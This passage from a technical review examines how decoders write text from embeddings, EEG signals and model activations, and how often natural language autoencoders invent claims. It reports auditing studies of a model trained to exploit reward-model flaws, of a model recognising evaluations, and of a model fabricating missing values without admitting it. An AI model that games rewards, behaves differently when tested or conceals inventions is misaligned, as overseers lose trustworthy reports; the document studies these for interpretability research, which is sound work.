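| 3 | 41.2% |
| 4 | 24.0% |

The sentence is fluent every time. It is also the most probable text given the vector, so a perfect search would return it too.

Real details aren't independent. A decoder that has written Crystal's name may then write a year and a city that fit him. In the extreme case, where the host determines the other three details, all four are right 30% of the time and all four are wrong the other 70%. The decoder still invents 2.8 details on average, but the invented details are now consistent with one another, which makes them harder to notice.

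### Posterior collapse

At the far end is a decoder that ignores its vector altogether. This happens in variational autoencoders, or VAEs. A VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the text, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over vectors for that text, z is a vector drawn from that distribution, and p(z) is a fixed distribution used for all texts. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z) and penalizes putting information about the text into the vector.

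A language model can already predict much of a sentence from the words so far, so the vector may not help enough to justify the KL penalty for using it. Kim and colleagues remark that such models are good enough that adding a hidden vector needs a very good reason. Training can end in posterior collapse, where q(z | x) equals p(z) for every text. The penalty is then zero, the vector contains no information about the text, and the decoder is a plain language model.

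Long, Cao and Cheung (2019), in *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*, measured how much the vector reveals about the text, using a collection of Yahoo texts. For a standard text VAE, the KL term and the estimated mutual information between vector and text were both 0.0, and the loss was 328.6 per text, against 328.0 for a language model with no vector. Changing how the encoder combines its word-by-word results raised the mutual information to 2.5 and lowered the loss to 327.2. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, 2.5 is enough to tell about 12 texts apart, and the test set had 10,000. The decoder must therefore still have relied on its language model for most of what it wrote.

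A collapsed decoder can still get a respectable score on BLEU-1, which counts only single matching words. *On the Encoder-Decoder Incompatibility in Variational Text Modeling and Beyond* (Wu, Wang and Wang, 2020) reports mutual information and BLEU-1 for several VAEs on Yelp reviews. One VAE had mutual information of just 0.03 and a BLEU-1 of 22.4, while the standard VAE had 8.28 and 28.7. The first VAE's decoder received almost no information about the particular review, yet it scored more than three quarters as high as the standard VAE, presumably because reviews share so many words.

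The comparison with inverters is limited, as Wu and colleagues also help to show. They tracked how strongly the signal reaching the decoder depended on the encoded text. In the VAE, this dependence rose early in training and later fell, while in an ordinary autoencoder, which has no KL penalty, it kept rising. Vec2text and SONAR have no KL penalty either, so nothing in their training pushes them to discard the vector.

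### Text from random vectors

In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) tested a way to encrypt stored embeddings. They converted the encrypted bytes into vectors and gave them to LLaMA3.2-1B-Chat, a small chat model, to decode. The model wrote grammatical text that had nothing to do with the original. Vectors drawn at random from a uniform distribution also produced well-formed sentences. When they decoded the same random vector repeatedly, the meaning changed considerably between runs. They suspect that the text reflects what the model learned in pretraining, including some memorised fragments.

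This is weak evidence, because Zhou and colleagues mention it as a curiosity and give no counts, and a chat model is a poor stand-in for a decoder trained at length on real embeddings. The variation between runs is still informative. Runs can differ only if the model picks tokens at random, and they differ a lot only if many texts are about equally probable. If the vector determined the text, the decoder would produce nearly the same sentence each time, so disagreement between samples can be a warning sign.

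### Noise tests on brain recordings

Better controls come from attempts to turn electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, taken from the scalp, into text. The input is a series of measurements instead of a text embedding, but the decoder still has to write a sentence from numbers. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a well-known system on ZuCo, a set of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. For each word, the system takes 840 numbers computed from the EEG. A small network converts them into vectors, and BART, a pretrained language model, writes the text. Training minimises cross-entropy on the sentence the person read.

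Jo and colleagues trained one copy of the model on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both. They scored every combination twice, once with BART continuing from its own earlier words, as it would have to in real use, and once with teacher forcing, which gives BART the true earlier words at each step. Earlier studies had used teacher forcing in their tests.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1, own earlier words | BLEU-1, true earlier words |
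|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The copy that never received EEG scored slightly better than the copy that did. Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores, because a language model given the true start of a sentence can often guess the next word.

The decoded sentences show what the prior looked like. One participant read a lukewarm film review, and the EEG-trained copy wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." For the same review, the copy trained and tested on random numbers wrote about a degree in political science from the University of Virginia. Another sentence was about Joseph H. Ball, an American politician born in November 1905. The EEG-trained copy again wrote that its subject was elected to the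 House, this time in 1920, when Ball was at most 15. It correctly identified a politician, but probably by luck, because the same model also wrote about an elected politician when the source was a film review. Without that comparison, the decoding would look like a partial success.

T5, another language model that Jo and colleagues tried, may be a partial exception. The copy trained on EEG lost 1.2 points when tested on random numbers instead, while the copy trained on random numbers changed by only 0.4. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, 2026) later ran eight models on ZuCo, including T5, and could not statistically distinguish the results with EEG from those with noise in any of their conditions.

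Giving up teacher forcing doesn't solve the problem. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that GLIM, a newer system built to work without it, still writes fluent sentences from pure noise. These sentences follow the same patterns as its output from real recordings, with openings such as "He was..." and "The movie...". The paper's alternative, SemKey, predicts a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG and gives those predictions to the language model. It also makes the language model draw on the EEG for every token. Given noise, SemKey produces disordered tokens, so a reader can see that something is wrong. A decoder can therefore avoid turning noise into fluent text, but such a decoder could still invent details when the signal is weak rather than absent.

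Zhang, Bao and colleagues blame the ZuCo data for the poor results, because EEG changes from day to day even when the same person thinks of the same sentence. They recorded a new dataset, COFETT, in which participants silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. They also changed the test so that models predict a sentence's embedding from the EEG instead of writing text, and the score is the correlation with the true embedding. With T5, the correlation was 16.9% for EEG and 6.3% for noise, and the other seven models also scored higher on EEG than on noise.

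That result suggests that EEG contains some information about language, but the evidence has weaknesses. For all eight models, the noise scores on COFETT and ZuCo are identical to two decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence if the two tests were run separately. Zhang, Bao and colleagues drew the training and test recordings from different sessions, but the sentences repeat between sessions, so a model could do well by recognising a familiar sentence. In the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) stress that picking out a candidate, reconstructing a meaning and transcribing exact words need different tests, even when all three produce text. A correlation between embeddings doesn't show that a decoder could write the right sentence.

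### Whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

With activation verbalizers, the prior can also supply facts about the world. For example, a verbalizer may be given an activation from a text about the United States and asked which currency the country uses. It may decode "dollar" from the activation, or it may decode only "United States" and supply the currency from its own training. The answer is correct either way, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the target model had computed the currency.

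Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate them. They call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a language model without further training. LIT fine-tunes the verbalizer on question-answer pairs from LatentQA and gives it every token's activations at one layer. The test questions covered six kinds of fact, including currencies, athletes' sports and the constellations that stars belong to.

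Li and colleagues began with a baseline that gave the language model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, this baseline got 64% of the answers right on average, as did LIT, while Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything beyond what the text provides.

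A verbalizer doesn't receive the input text, so Li and colleagues tested whether it could be recovering the text from the activations. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million web passages, used it to reconstruct each input from the activations at layer 15, and gave the reconstruction to a language model along with the question. This method matched the 64% average of LIT, a verbalizer. Li and colleagues write that inversion always beats verbalization when both use only layer 15, but in their results LIT scored higher on athletes' positions (68% to 58%) and sports (83% to 76%). It is safer to conclude that recovering the text and then answering from general knowledge is enough to explain most of LIT's score.

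In their most revealing tests, Li and colleagues made up personas with six attributes, such as a home country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews about them. In the original set, PersonaQA, the attributes fit the names, so a persona whose name is typical of a country is likely to come from there. A shuffled set breaks that link, and in a fantasy set, the attributes are invented as well as the people. The verbalizer was not trained on any of the biographies.

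LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the original set but 3% of the time on the shuffled set, although the target model had been trained on the shuffled facts. Its answers about shuffled personas also matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was evidently inferring the attributes from the names. On the fantasy set, where names give no useful clue, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on every attribute.

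Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer about the fantasy world. When the target model also knew the fantasy facts, Patchscopes averaged 35% over the six attributes and LIT 24%. When the target knew none of them, the averages were 37% and 27%. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero in the second case, because the activations contained none of these facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the hits were lucky. Still, the averages show no sign that the target model's knowledge mattered.

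The study covers only models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly uses short questions. More training data may also help, since *Activation Oracles* (2025) found that verbalizers' accuracy on PersonaQA rose with it. The fine-tuned target models answered open questions about the personas with over 80% accuracy but got only about 55% of yes/no questions right, which is close to chance. In the Llama and Qwen families, the verbalizers did better on the yes/no questions than the target models themselves. Near-chance accuracy is easy to beat, but the result is some evidence that a verbalizer can read facts it was never taught, and it makes the zeros in the fantasy test look less like a fixed limit.

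### When the vector is informative

Supporters of the recovery view can accept nearly all of these results. Under Bayes's rule, a decoder that receives noise should rely on its prior, because it has no other information. Its behavior on noise doesn't show how much it relies on the prior when the vector is informative. In the constructed comparison of Crystal and Reiner, the same prior favored Crystal throughout, but Reiner became more probable once the vector fitted Reiner much better.

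There is good evidence that real vectors can overrule the prior in this way, including the fake names that vec2text recovered from hospital notes. The results of Li and colleagues support the same conclusion for part of the answer. When they trained a Ministral verbalizer on activations from Llama, it averaged about 8% on the six kinds of fact, compared with 64% for the Llama verbalizer. Evidently, a verbalizer that can't read the activation can't guess the answer from the question. The verbalizer may know the currency already, but it has to get the country from the activation.

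Measuring how much the prior contributes in a particular system requires a control for that system. *Brain-to-text*, a study of speech decoding from electrodes on the surface of the brain, creates one by shifting the training recordings by half their length while leaving the labels in place. The signals are still typical brain activity, but they no longer match the words. Anything the system decodes after this training comes from its language model and dictionary, and any improvement with correctly matched recordings comes from the brain signals. Testing an inverter on the vectors of different texts would serve the same purpose.

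The decoder's language model probably contributes more to some details of a sentence than to others. Vec2text's first draft about Nabo Gass had the right name but only plausible guesses for the date and town. Later rounds recovered the actual date and town from the same vector.

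## The view that decoded text is useful even when many of its claims are unsupported

Users of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can accept that a decoder fills gaps from its own training. They hold that a description of an activation can be wrong about most of its details and still point an auditor towards something true that would otherwise be hard to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs at Anthropic, report many false claims in the NLAs' output but still use it. On this view, the number of false claims matters less than whether a reader can tell which claims to take seriously.

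### How a natural language autoencoder works

The method uses three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target, stays fixed and supplies the activations. A second, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and a third, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was about two thirds of the way through the Claude models.

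Let h be the activation, z the description and ĥ the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many activations. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every description would have an FVE of 0. If the average squared error were 0.2 and the average squared distance from h̄ were 0.8, the FVE would be 0.75.

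Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with supervised training, because a verbalizer that is just a copy of the model writes nonsense. It has never received an activation from a late layer where it normally receives a word. For the training data, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists, in at most 200 words, the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Claude is encouraged to quote the snippet, and the last feature must describe how the snippet ends. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is around 0.3 to 0.4.

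The supervised stage probably already encourages guessing, because Claude wrote the summary from the whole snippet and the verbalizer has to match it from one vector.

Reinforcement learning follows, and each round has three steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor takes one training step towards reproducing the activations from those descriptions.
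3. The verbalizer is rewarded for low reconstruction error, so the descriptions that worked best become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. To keep the text fluent, they also penalize drifting too far from the supervised verbalizer. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

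None of the three steps compares the description with the source text. The verbalizer is penalized for a false claim only if the claim makes the reconstruction worse.

### What auditors do with the descriptions

The clearest success involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over five such conversations. In each one, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began to answer, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". The team therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.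 They searched the training data and found such examples.

An auditor in this position doesn't need a reliable description. One recurring word suggested a hypothesis, and the training data confirmed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a question-answering verbalizer would have helped less, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. If somebody had asked, the question would have suggested the answer.

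They also ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training material described these flaws in a made-up Oxford study. The model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an auditing agent, itself a language model, succeeded if it worked out the motive behind them. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the fictional study, although it wasn't mentioned in the NLA's own training data. So a specific detail can be right, and in this case it was the most useful part of the output.

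A third use is to compare counts instead of trusting any one description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented a task as a test without mentioning it. They decoded 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% on conversations with real users. If the verbalizer often invented references to evaluations, a rule that requires only one hit in 50 would have flagged far more of the real conversations. So the verbalizer must invent these references much less often than it gets names or quotations wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such figures only for comparisons, and the 26% doesn't measure how confident the model was.

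### What the developers found about false claims

When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a man and a carrot, the NLA's description correctly indicated that the second line would end in "rabbit". It also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt.

To study such errors more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary web-style text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each description and judged them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about particular people or quotations. False claims were usually related to the text in some way. For a passage on Korean royal history, for instance, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. The annals fit the subject, but the passage doesn't mention them by that title.

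They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more, on average, than deleting a false one. They thought further training might therefore reduce fabrication, because a verbalizer rewarded for good reconstruction should write more true claims. But the share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

Useless false claims may persist because training neither rewards nor penalizes them, while the penalty for drifting from the supervised verbalizer favors keeping the detailed style of Claude's summaries. The reconstructor evidently got some useful information from other false claims, since in the deletion test, false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones.

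Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from these results that readers should trust themes over details and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They decoded the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the decodings of earlier tokens. Both rules hold only on average. A recurring claim is also weaker evidence than the same number of independent readings would be, because neighboring activations have a lot in common and a verbalizer could make the same wrong guess at each of them.

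### Counting unsupported claims in open models

Anthropic released NLAs for several open models, which allowed Lek and colleagues to measure fabrication in them directly. They used unaltered activations from ordinary text as inputs. Their judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, checked the claims in each description against the source text and counted reasonable inferences as supported. The judge did not assess predictions about how the text would continue or statements about the model's hidden computation.

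Lek and colleagues report both assertion risk, which is the share of assessed claims that fail this check, and confabulated token coverage, which is the share of the description's tokens that the failed claims take up. Suppose a 150-token description makes ten assessed claims, and the eight that fail take up 90 tokens. Its assertion risk is 80% and its coverage is 60%. Coverage can be lower because the description also includes predictions about the rest of the text, which take up tokens but don't count as fabricated.

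The same judge was then tested on how much it could learn about the source text from a description alone. In the classification tests, it answered multiple-choice questions about the source, such as its topic, its tense or whether it contained a certain name. In the continuation test, it had to pick the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates, so random guessing would score 10%.

| NLA | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | Classification accuracy | Continuation accuracy |
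|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |
| Rerun, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 68.3% | 79.7% | 97.6% |
| Rerun, Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 44.2% | 84.2% | 96.2% |
| Rerun, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 41.5% | 77.5% | 96.0% |

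For every released NLA, at least three quarters of the assessed claims failed, but the judge nearly always found the right continuation. The reruns, which are NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves with Anthropic's settings, show the same pattern.

The two larger released models had lower assertion risk than the two smaller ones, a mildly encouraging sign that scale may help. But the two Qwen NLAs differ by almost nine points even though they describe the same target model. They were trained on different data and started from different summaries, so these choices may matter about as much as size.

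One example is the singer whose real surname came back in three wrong versions. The source is a single sentence that says Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives his real name. The description contains three false full names, each presented as his real one. A reader could correctly learn from it that the source reveals somebody's real name, but not what the name is. In this case, the contradictions show that the details are guesses. With only one of the three names, the description would have looked much more trustworthy.

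### Better reconstruction and weaker support

Fabrication got worse during training in the reruns. As the FVE rose, so did assertion risk, and the descriptions also became less well written. Lek and colleagues combine the two trends in an index,

I = ½ (R / R₀ + D / D₀)

where R is assertion risk, D is the number of writing defects per description, and R₀ and D₀ are their values before reinforcement learning. The index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

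These correlations are easy to misread as correlations between FVE and fabrication. Assertion risk rose by at most about 11 points and ended near 80%, so R / R₀ can't have grown by much more than a sixth. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description and ended at around 1.5, so D / D₀ roughly doubled. Most of the movement in the index must come from the writing. Two quantities that both climb during training will also correlate whether or not one causes the other, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more fabrication. (Flow-NLA, their own variant with a different reward, had a much smaller increase.)

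If assertion risk ended near 80% after rising by at most 11 points during reinforcement learning, about two thirds or more of the claims were already failing when that stage began. This fits the idea that the supervised stage teaches the verbalizer to guess.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate in Claude models with a different judge, while Lek and colleagues cite a study of NLA initialization in which claims became less plausible during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report better results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and write that every evaluation improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, including the share of correct claims among those a judge could mark correct or incorrect. Their starting summaries were shorter, with two or three features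 instead of four or five, which gave the models less to make up. Nobody has yet compared the different training recipes using the same judge, so the safest reading is that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably reduce fabrication and sometimes increases it.

### How a mostly false description can identify its text

Bazzani and Mossing give an example in which the NLA's description gets details wrong but the general subject right. The source text announces a university event. The winner will receive Cornell gift cards, students who completed three years of Korean will get a mention, and the text breaks off partway through saying that the Korean Language Program hopes to "raise awareness of" something. The NLA's description places the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, adds cultural lunches and students from China, and never mentions Cornell. But it includes a Korean language group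 on an American campus and a promotional event, and it ends with the words "awareness of".

A reader could probably match that description to the right text among ten at once, unless another was also about Korean classes. Picking one text from ten takes only about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), and the theme alone could supply that. The false details may even help, because "Loyola" fits a campus announcement better than a recipe. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* similarly reports that a description was enough to identify its own activation among 40 in 95% of cases, but that distinguishing a true description from a fluent alternative containing a false claim was much harder. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests, identifying a text is a lower standard than describing it correctly.

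The reconstructor can also do well without a description. Bazzani and Mossing trained one that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 positions. Evidently a large part of an activation depends on the most recent words, so a verbalizer that gets the ending roughly right earns much of its reward.

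Training can reward false details. The reconstructor trains on whatever the verbalizer writes, so if the verbalizer tends to write "Loyola" for any American campus, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Loyola" as a sign of an American campus. Suppose "a university event" gives a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the activation, and "an event at Loyola" raises it to 0.85. For two vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos, so it falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the false version receives a higher reward.

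A code of this kind would be hard to detect by rewording the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly each time. They reasonably conclude that the NLA's descriptions don't contain information hidden in odd phrasing. But a French translation still contains the name Loyola, so the result is compatible with false names acting as signals.

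Descriptions contain more than the theme. Lek and colleagues matched each source with another that used similar words, then wrote a question with a different answer for each. Their illustration pairs "Alice lent Bob a book" with "Bob lent Alice a book" and asks who lent the book. The judge had two possible answers and was at chance without a description. The right description raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.19 to 0.29 before reinforcement learning and by 0.31 to 0.49 late in training, out of a possible 0.69 (log 2). This means the judge typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 at first and 0.68 to 0.82 later. So the descriptions gained real detail even as more of their claims were unsupported, but a reader relying on them for a question like this would still often be wrong.

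### Whether a description adds anything to the text

An auditor normally has the conversation that produced the activation, so they don't need an NLA to choose the right continuation of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of the tests they use to track an NLA's progress, and the same must be true of most of the tests in the table. High scores on these tests show that information from the input can be recovered from the activation, which is necessary for an NLA to be useful but not sufficient.

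Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for facts that a model's activations contain but that the model can't state. They used posts by bloggers of different ages, prose from three historical periods and English essays by speakers of nine native languages, and removed any document that revealed the age, period or native language. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name this attribute, using 32 wordings of the question, and gave it either the document or only NLA descriptions from four to eight random positions. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document for almost every wording.

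This is the best evidence that an imperfect description can be worth more than the text itself, but it applies to a weak reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was from the descriptions, so an auditor with access to a stronger model could have asked it to read the document. The auditor doesn't have that option when the model under audit is the strongest one available. The result may not hold for such a model, though, because a model as capable as Opus 4.8 can already identify these particular attributes from the text.

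Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could explain why Qwen had answered a question wrongly. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They then checked whether the NLA's description of the last mark could be used to tell if the mark had caused the error or Qwen would have made it anyway. Scores rose early in training and then stayed level, and none of their improvements to the NLA helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behavior.

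With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less useful for dating historical prose and less likely to mention a plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. The verbalizer may drop such information because it adds little to the reconstruction, and replace it with something that adds more. A rising FVE is therefore a poor guide to whether an NLA is becoming more useful or whether its claims are true.

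### Claims that the source text can't settle

The claims that matter most to an auditor are about the model, but neither of the two main studies of fabrication measures how often those claims are wrong. Lek and colleagues exclude statements about hidden computation from both of their scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their findings about false claims apply only to claims about the input text. A verbalizer that invents universities might also invent motives, which are much harder to check.

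Correct reports of a model's inferences can also raise assertion risk. The claim that the user spoke Russian, which led researchers to the faulty training data, would probably have counted as unsupported because nothing in the English prompts stated it. Assertion risk combines contradicted and unsupported claims, so it is hard to tell how many of the open models' failed claims are of this kind. A wrong surname can't be explained this way when the source gives the right one.

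The judge is another source of error. Lek and colleagues used one language model for all the judging and list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Only a very inaccurate judge could turn a low rate of fabrication into one of 76% or more. The rise of up to 11 points during training is less certain, because a modest change in how the judge treats badly written claims could explain part of it.

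Bazzani and Mossing checked one kind of claim about a model's internal state. They gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because information was missing, and kept the cases where Qwen reliably made up the missing value without admitting it. They then decoded activations from the invented passage and asked a judge whether the descriptions indicated an invention. Some plainly did, with phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts where Qwen had invented nothing, the judge flagged only about 1% of descriptions. An NLA that often gets names and places wrong can therefore still help an auditor detect invention, with fairly few false positives. How often it catches a real invention is less certain, because the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare versions of the method.

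## What decoders write when the vector is noisy, blended or predicted

Natural language autoencoders produce false statements even about unaltered activations of ordinary text. Many decoders receive worse input. A company may add noise to its stored vectors to stop thieves from recovering the text, and a system that plans in sentence vectors or interprets brain recordings can only estimate the vector it passes to the decoder. The decoder might then produce garbage, lose details gradually, or keep producing fluent but unsupported sentences.

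The text decoded from a noisy, blended or predicted vector depends on how the vector is wrong and on the kinds of vectors in the decoder's training data. Fluent invention is the hardest outcome to measure, because most of the experiments count matching words rather than false claims.

### How far noise moves a vector

The usual test adds an independent random number to every entry of the vector e, which gives e + σε. Each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the strength. The squared length of the noise is σ²(ε₁² + … + ε_d²). Each squared term averages 1, so the sum averages d, the number of entries, and the expected displacement is about

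‖σε‖ ≈ σ√d

For σ = 0.01 and the 768 numbers of a GTR-base vector, the displacement is 0.01 × 27.7, or about 0.28. Because the vector has so many entries, the displacement varies by only a few percent from one draw to the next.

If a vector has length 1, as the vectors of search encoders often do, its entries are typically only about 0.036 in size, so noise of 0.01 per entry is more than a quarter as long as the vector. The expected cosine between the clean and noisy vectors is about 1/√(1 + σ²d), where σ is the noise per entry and d is the number of entries, which gives 0.96 here.

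### Vec2text under noise

Morris and colleagues tested noise as a defence against their own method. They added it to GTR vectors of 32-token texts, ran ten rounds of correction, and checked whether search still worked. They had trained the decoder only on clean vectors. In the table, NDCG@10 rates the first ten search results on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cosines are based on the assumption that the vectors have length 1.

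| σ | Displacement | Cosine with clean vector | BLEU | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 28 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

(The paper's running text gives the second noise level as 0.1, but its table of results has 0.001.)

At σ = 0.01, the decoder loses 87% of its BLEU score, while search loses only 2% of its quality. Much of the difference is geometric. Search compares the stored vector with a query vector q, so noise changes the score from q · e to q · e + q · (σε). If q has length 1, the added term is typically only 0.01 in size, because most of the noise points in directions irrelevant to the query. The decoder uses the whole vector, so the full displacement of 0.28 affects it.

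The corrector in vec2text is especially vulnerable to noise because it relies on the difference between the target vector and the draft's vector. A draft whose cosine with the clean target is 0.99 differs from it by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 0.14. The noise is twice that length and doesn't shrink as the drafts improve.

Still, the noise probably hasn't erased the text. For example, the draft about Nabo Gass with the false date and town has a vector whose cosine with the source's is 0.99, so the source scores 0.01 higher against the clean vector. The noise typically changes this gap by σ × 0.14, or 0.0014, which is about a seventh of the gap. A search that tried both texts would almost always pick the source. This calculation, which again assumes length 1, suggests that most of the fall from 80 to 10 comes from the decoder's inability to use noisy vectors. Morris and colleagues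 say that training with noise might reverse some of the loss, which would support the recovery view, but they did not test it.

We can't tell from either result what the decoder wrote. A BLEU of 0.15 means almost no runs of words survive, but the output could be garbage or fluent text on another subject. A BLEU of 10 is even harder to interpret. The older GPT-2 decoder in the same paper had a BLEU of 1.0 but a token F1 of 47, so a text with a very low BLEU can still contain many correct words. Morris and colleagues also caution that someone who can't reconstruct the text from a noisy vector might still infer the clinical area or the treatment.

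Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five BEIR collections, with 1,000 documents from each. They found the same trend and the same best setting for the defence, σ = 0.01. Their BLEU scores were lower, which they attribute to their choice of collections.

Besides its effect on the two collections already described, 8-bit rounding in their experiment lowered BLEU from 38.5 to 16.0 on financial questions and answers, from 56.6 to 24.2 on scientific abstracts and from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora questions. Yet rounding moves a vector very little. It divides the range up to the largest entry, M, into 127 steps, and the rounding errors of 768 entries add up to a displacement of about 0.06M. In a vector of length 1, M can't exceed 1 and is probably far smaller. Random noise with a displacement of 0.03 lowered BLEU by only a tenth, but rounding lowered it by between a quarter and two thirds. Perhaps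 the vectors are not of length 1, or the difference comes from the texts used. Otherwise, the distance a vector moves is a poor predictor of how much BLEU will fall.

### An autoencoder that tolerates noise

A newer decoder is far less sensitive. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) turns a small language model into an autoencoder called LLMAE. LLMAE appends 256 extra tokens to a text and represents the text by the activations at those tokens, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The remaining layers must reproduce the text from these 256 vectors without access to the original. The version built on Qwen2.5-0.5B reproduces 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, and the version built on Gemma-3-270M reproduces 70.6%.

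Pathak and colleagues added noise to every number in the Gemma version's representations. Perplexity, the last column, measures how poorly another language model, GPT-2 Large, predicts the decoded text. The original texts have a perplexity of 24.1.

| σ | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.25 | 99.1 | 24.7 |
| 0.5 | 92.7 | 31.2 |

The loss is gradual. Perplexity rises at the last step, which suggests that at least some of the errors read badly, so a careful reader might notice them.

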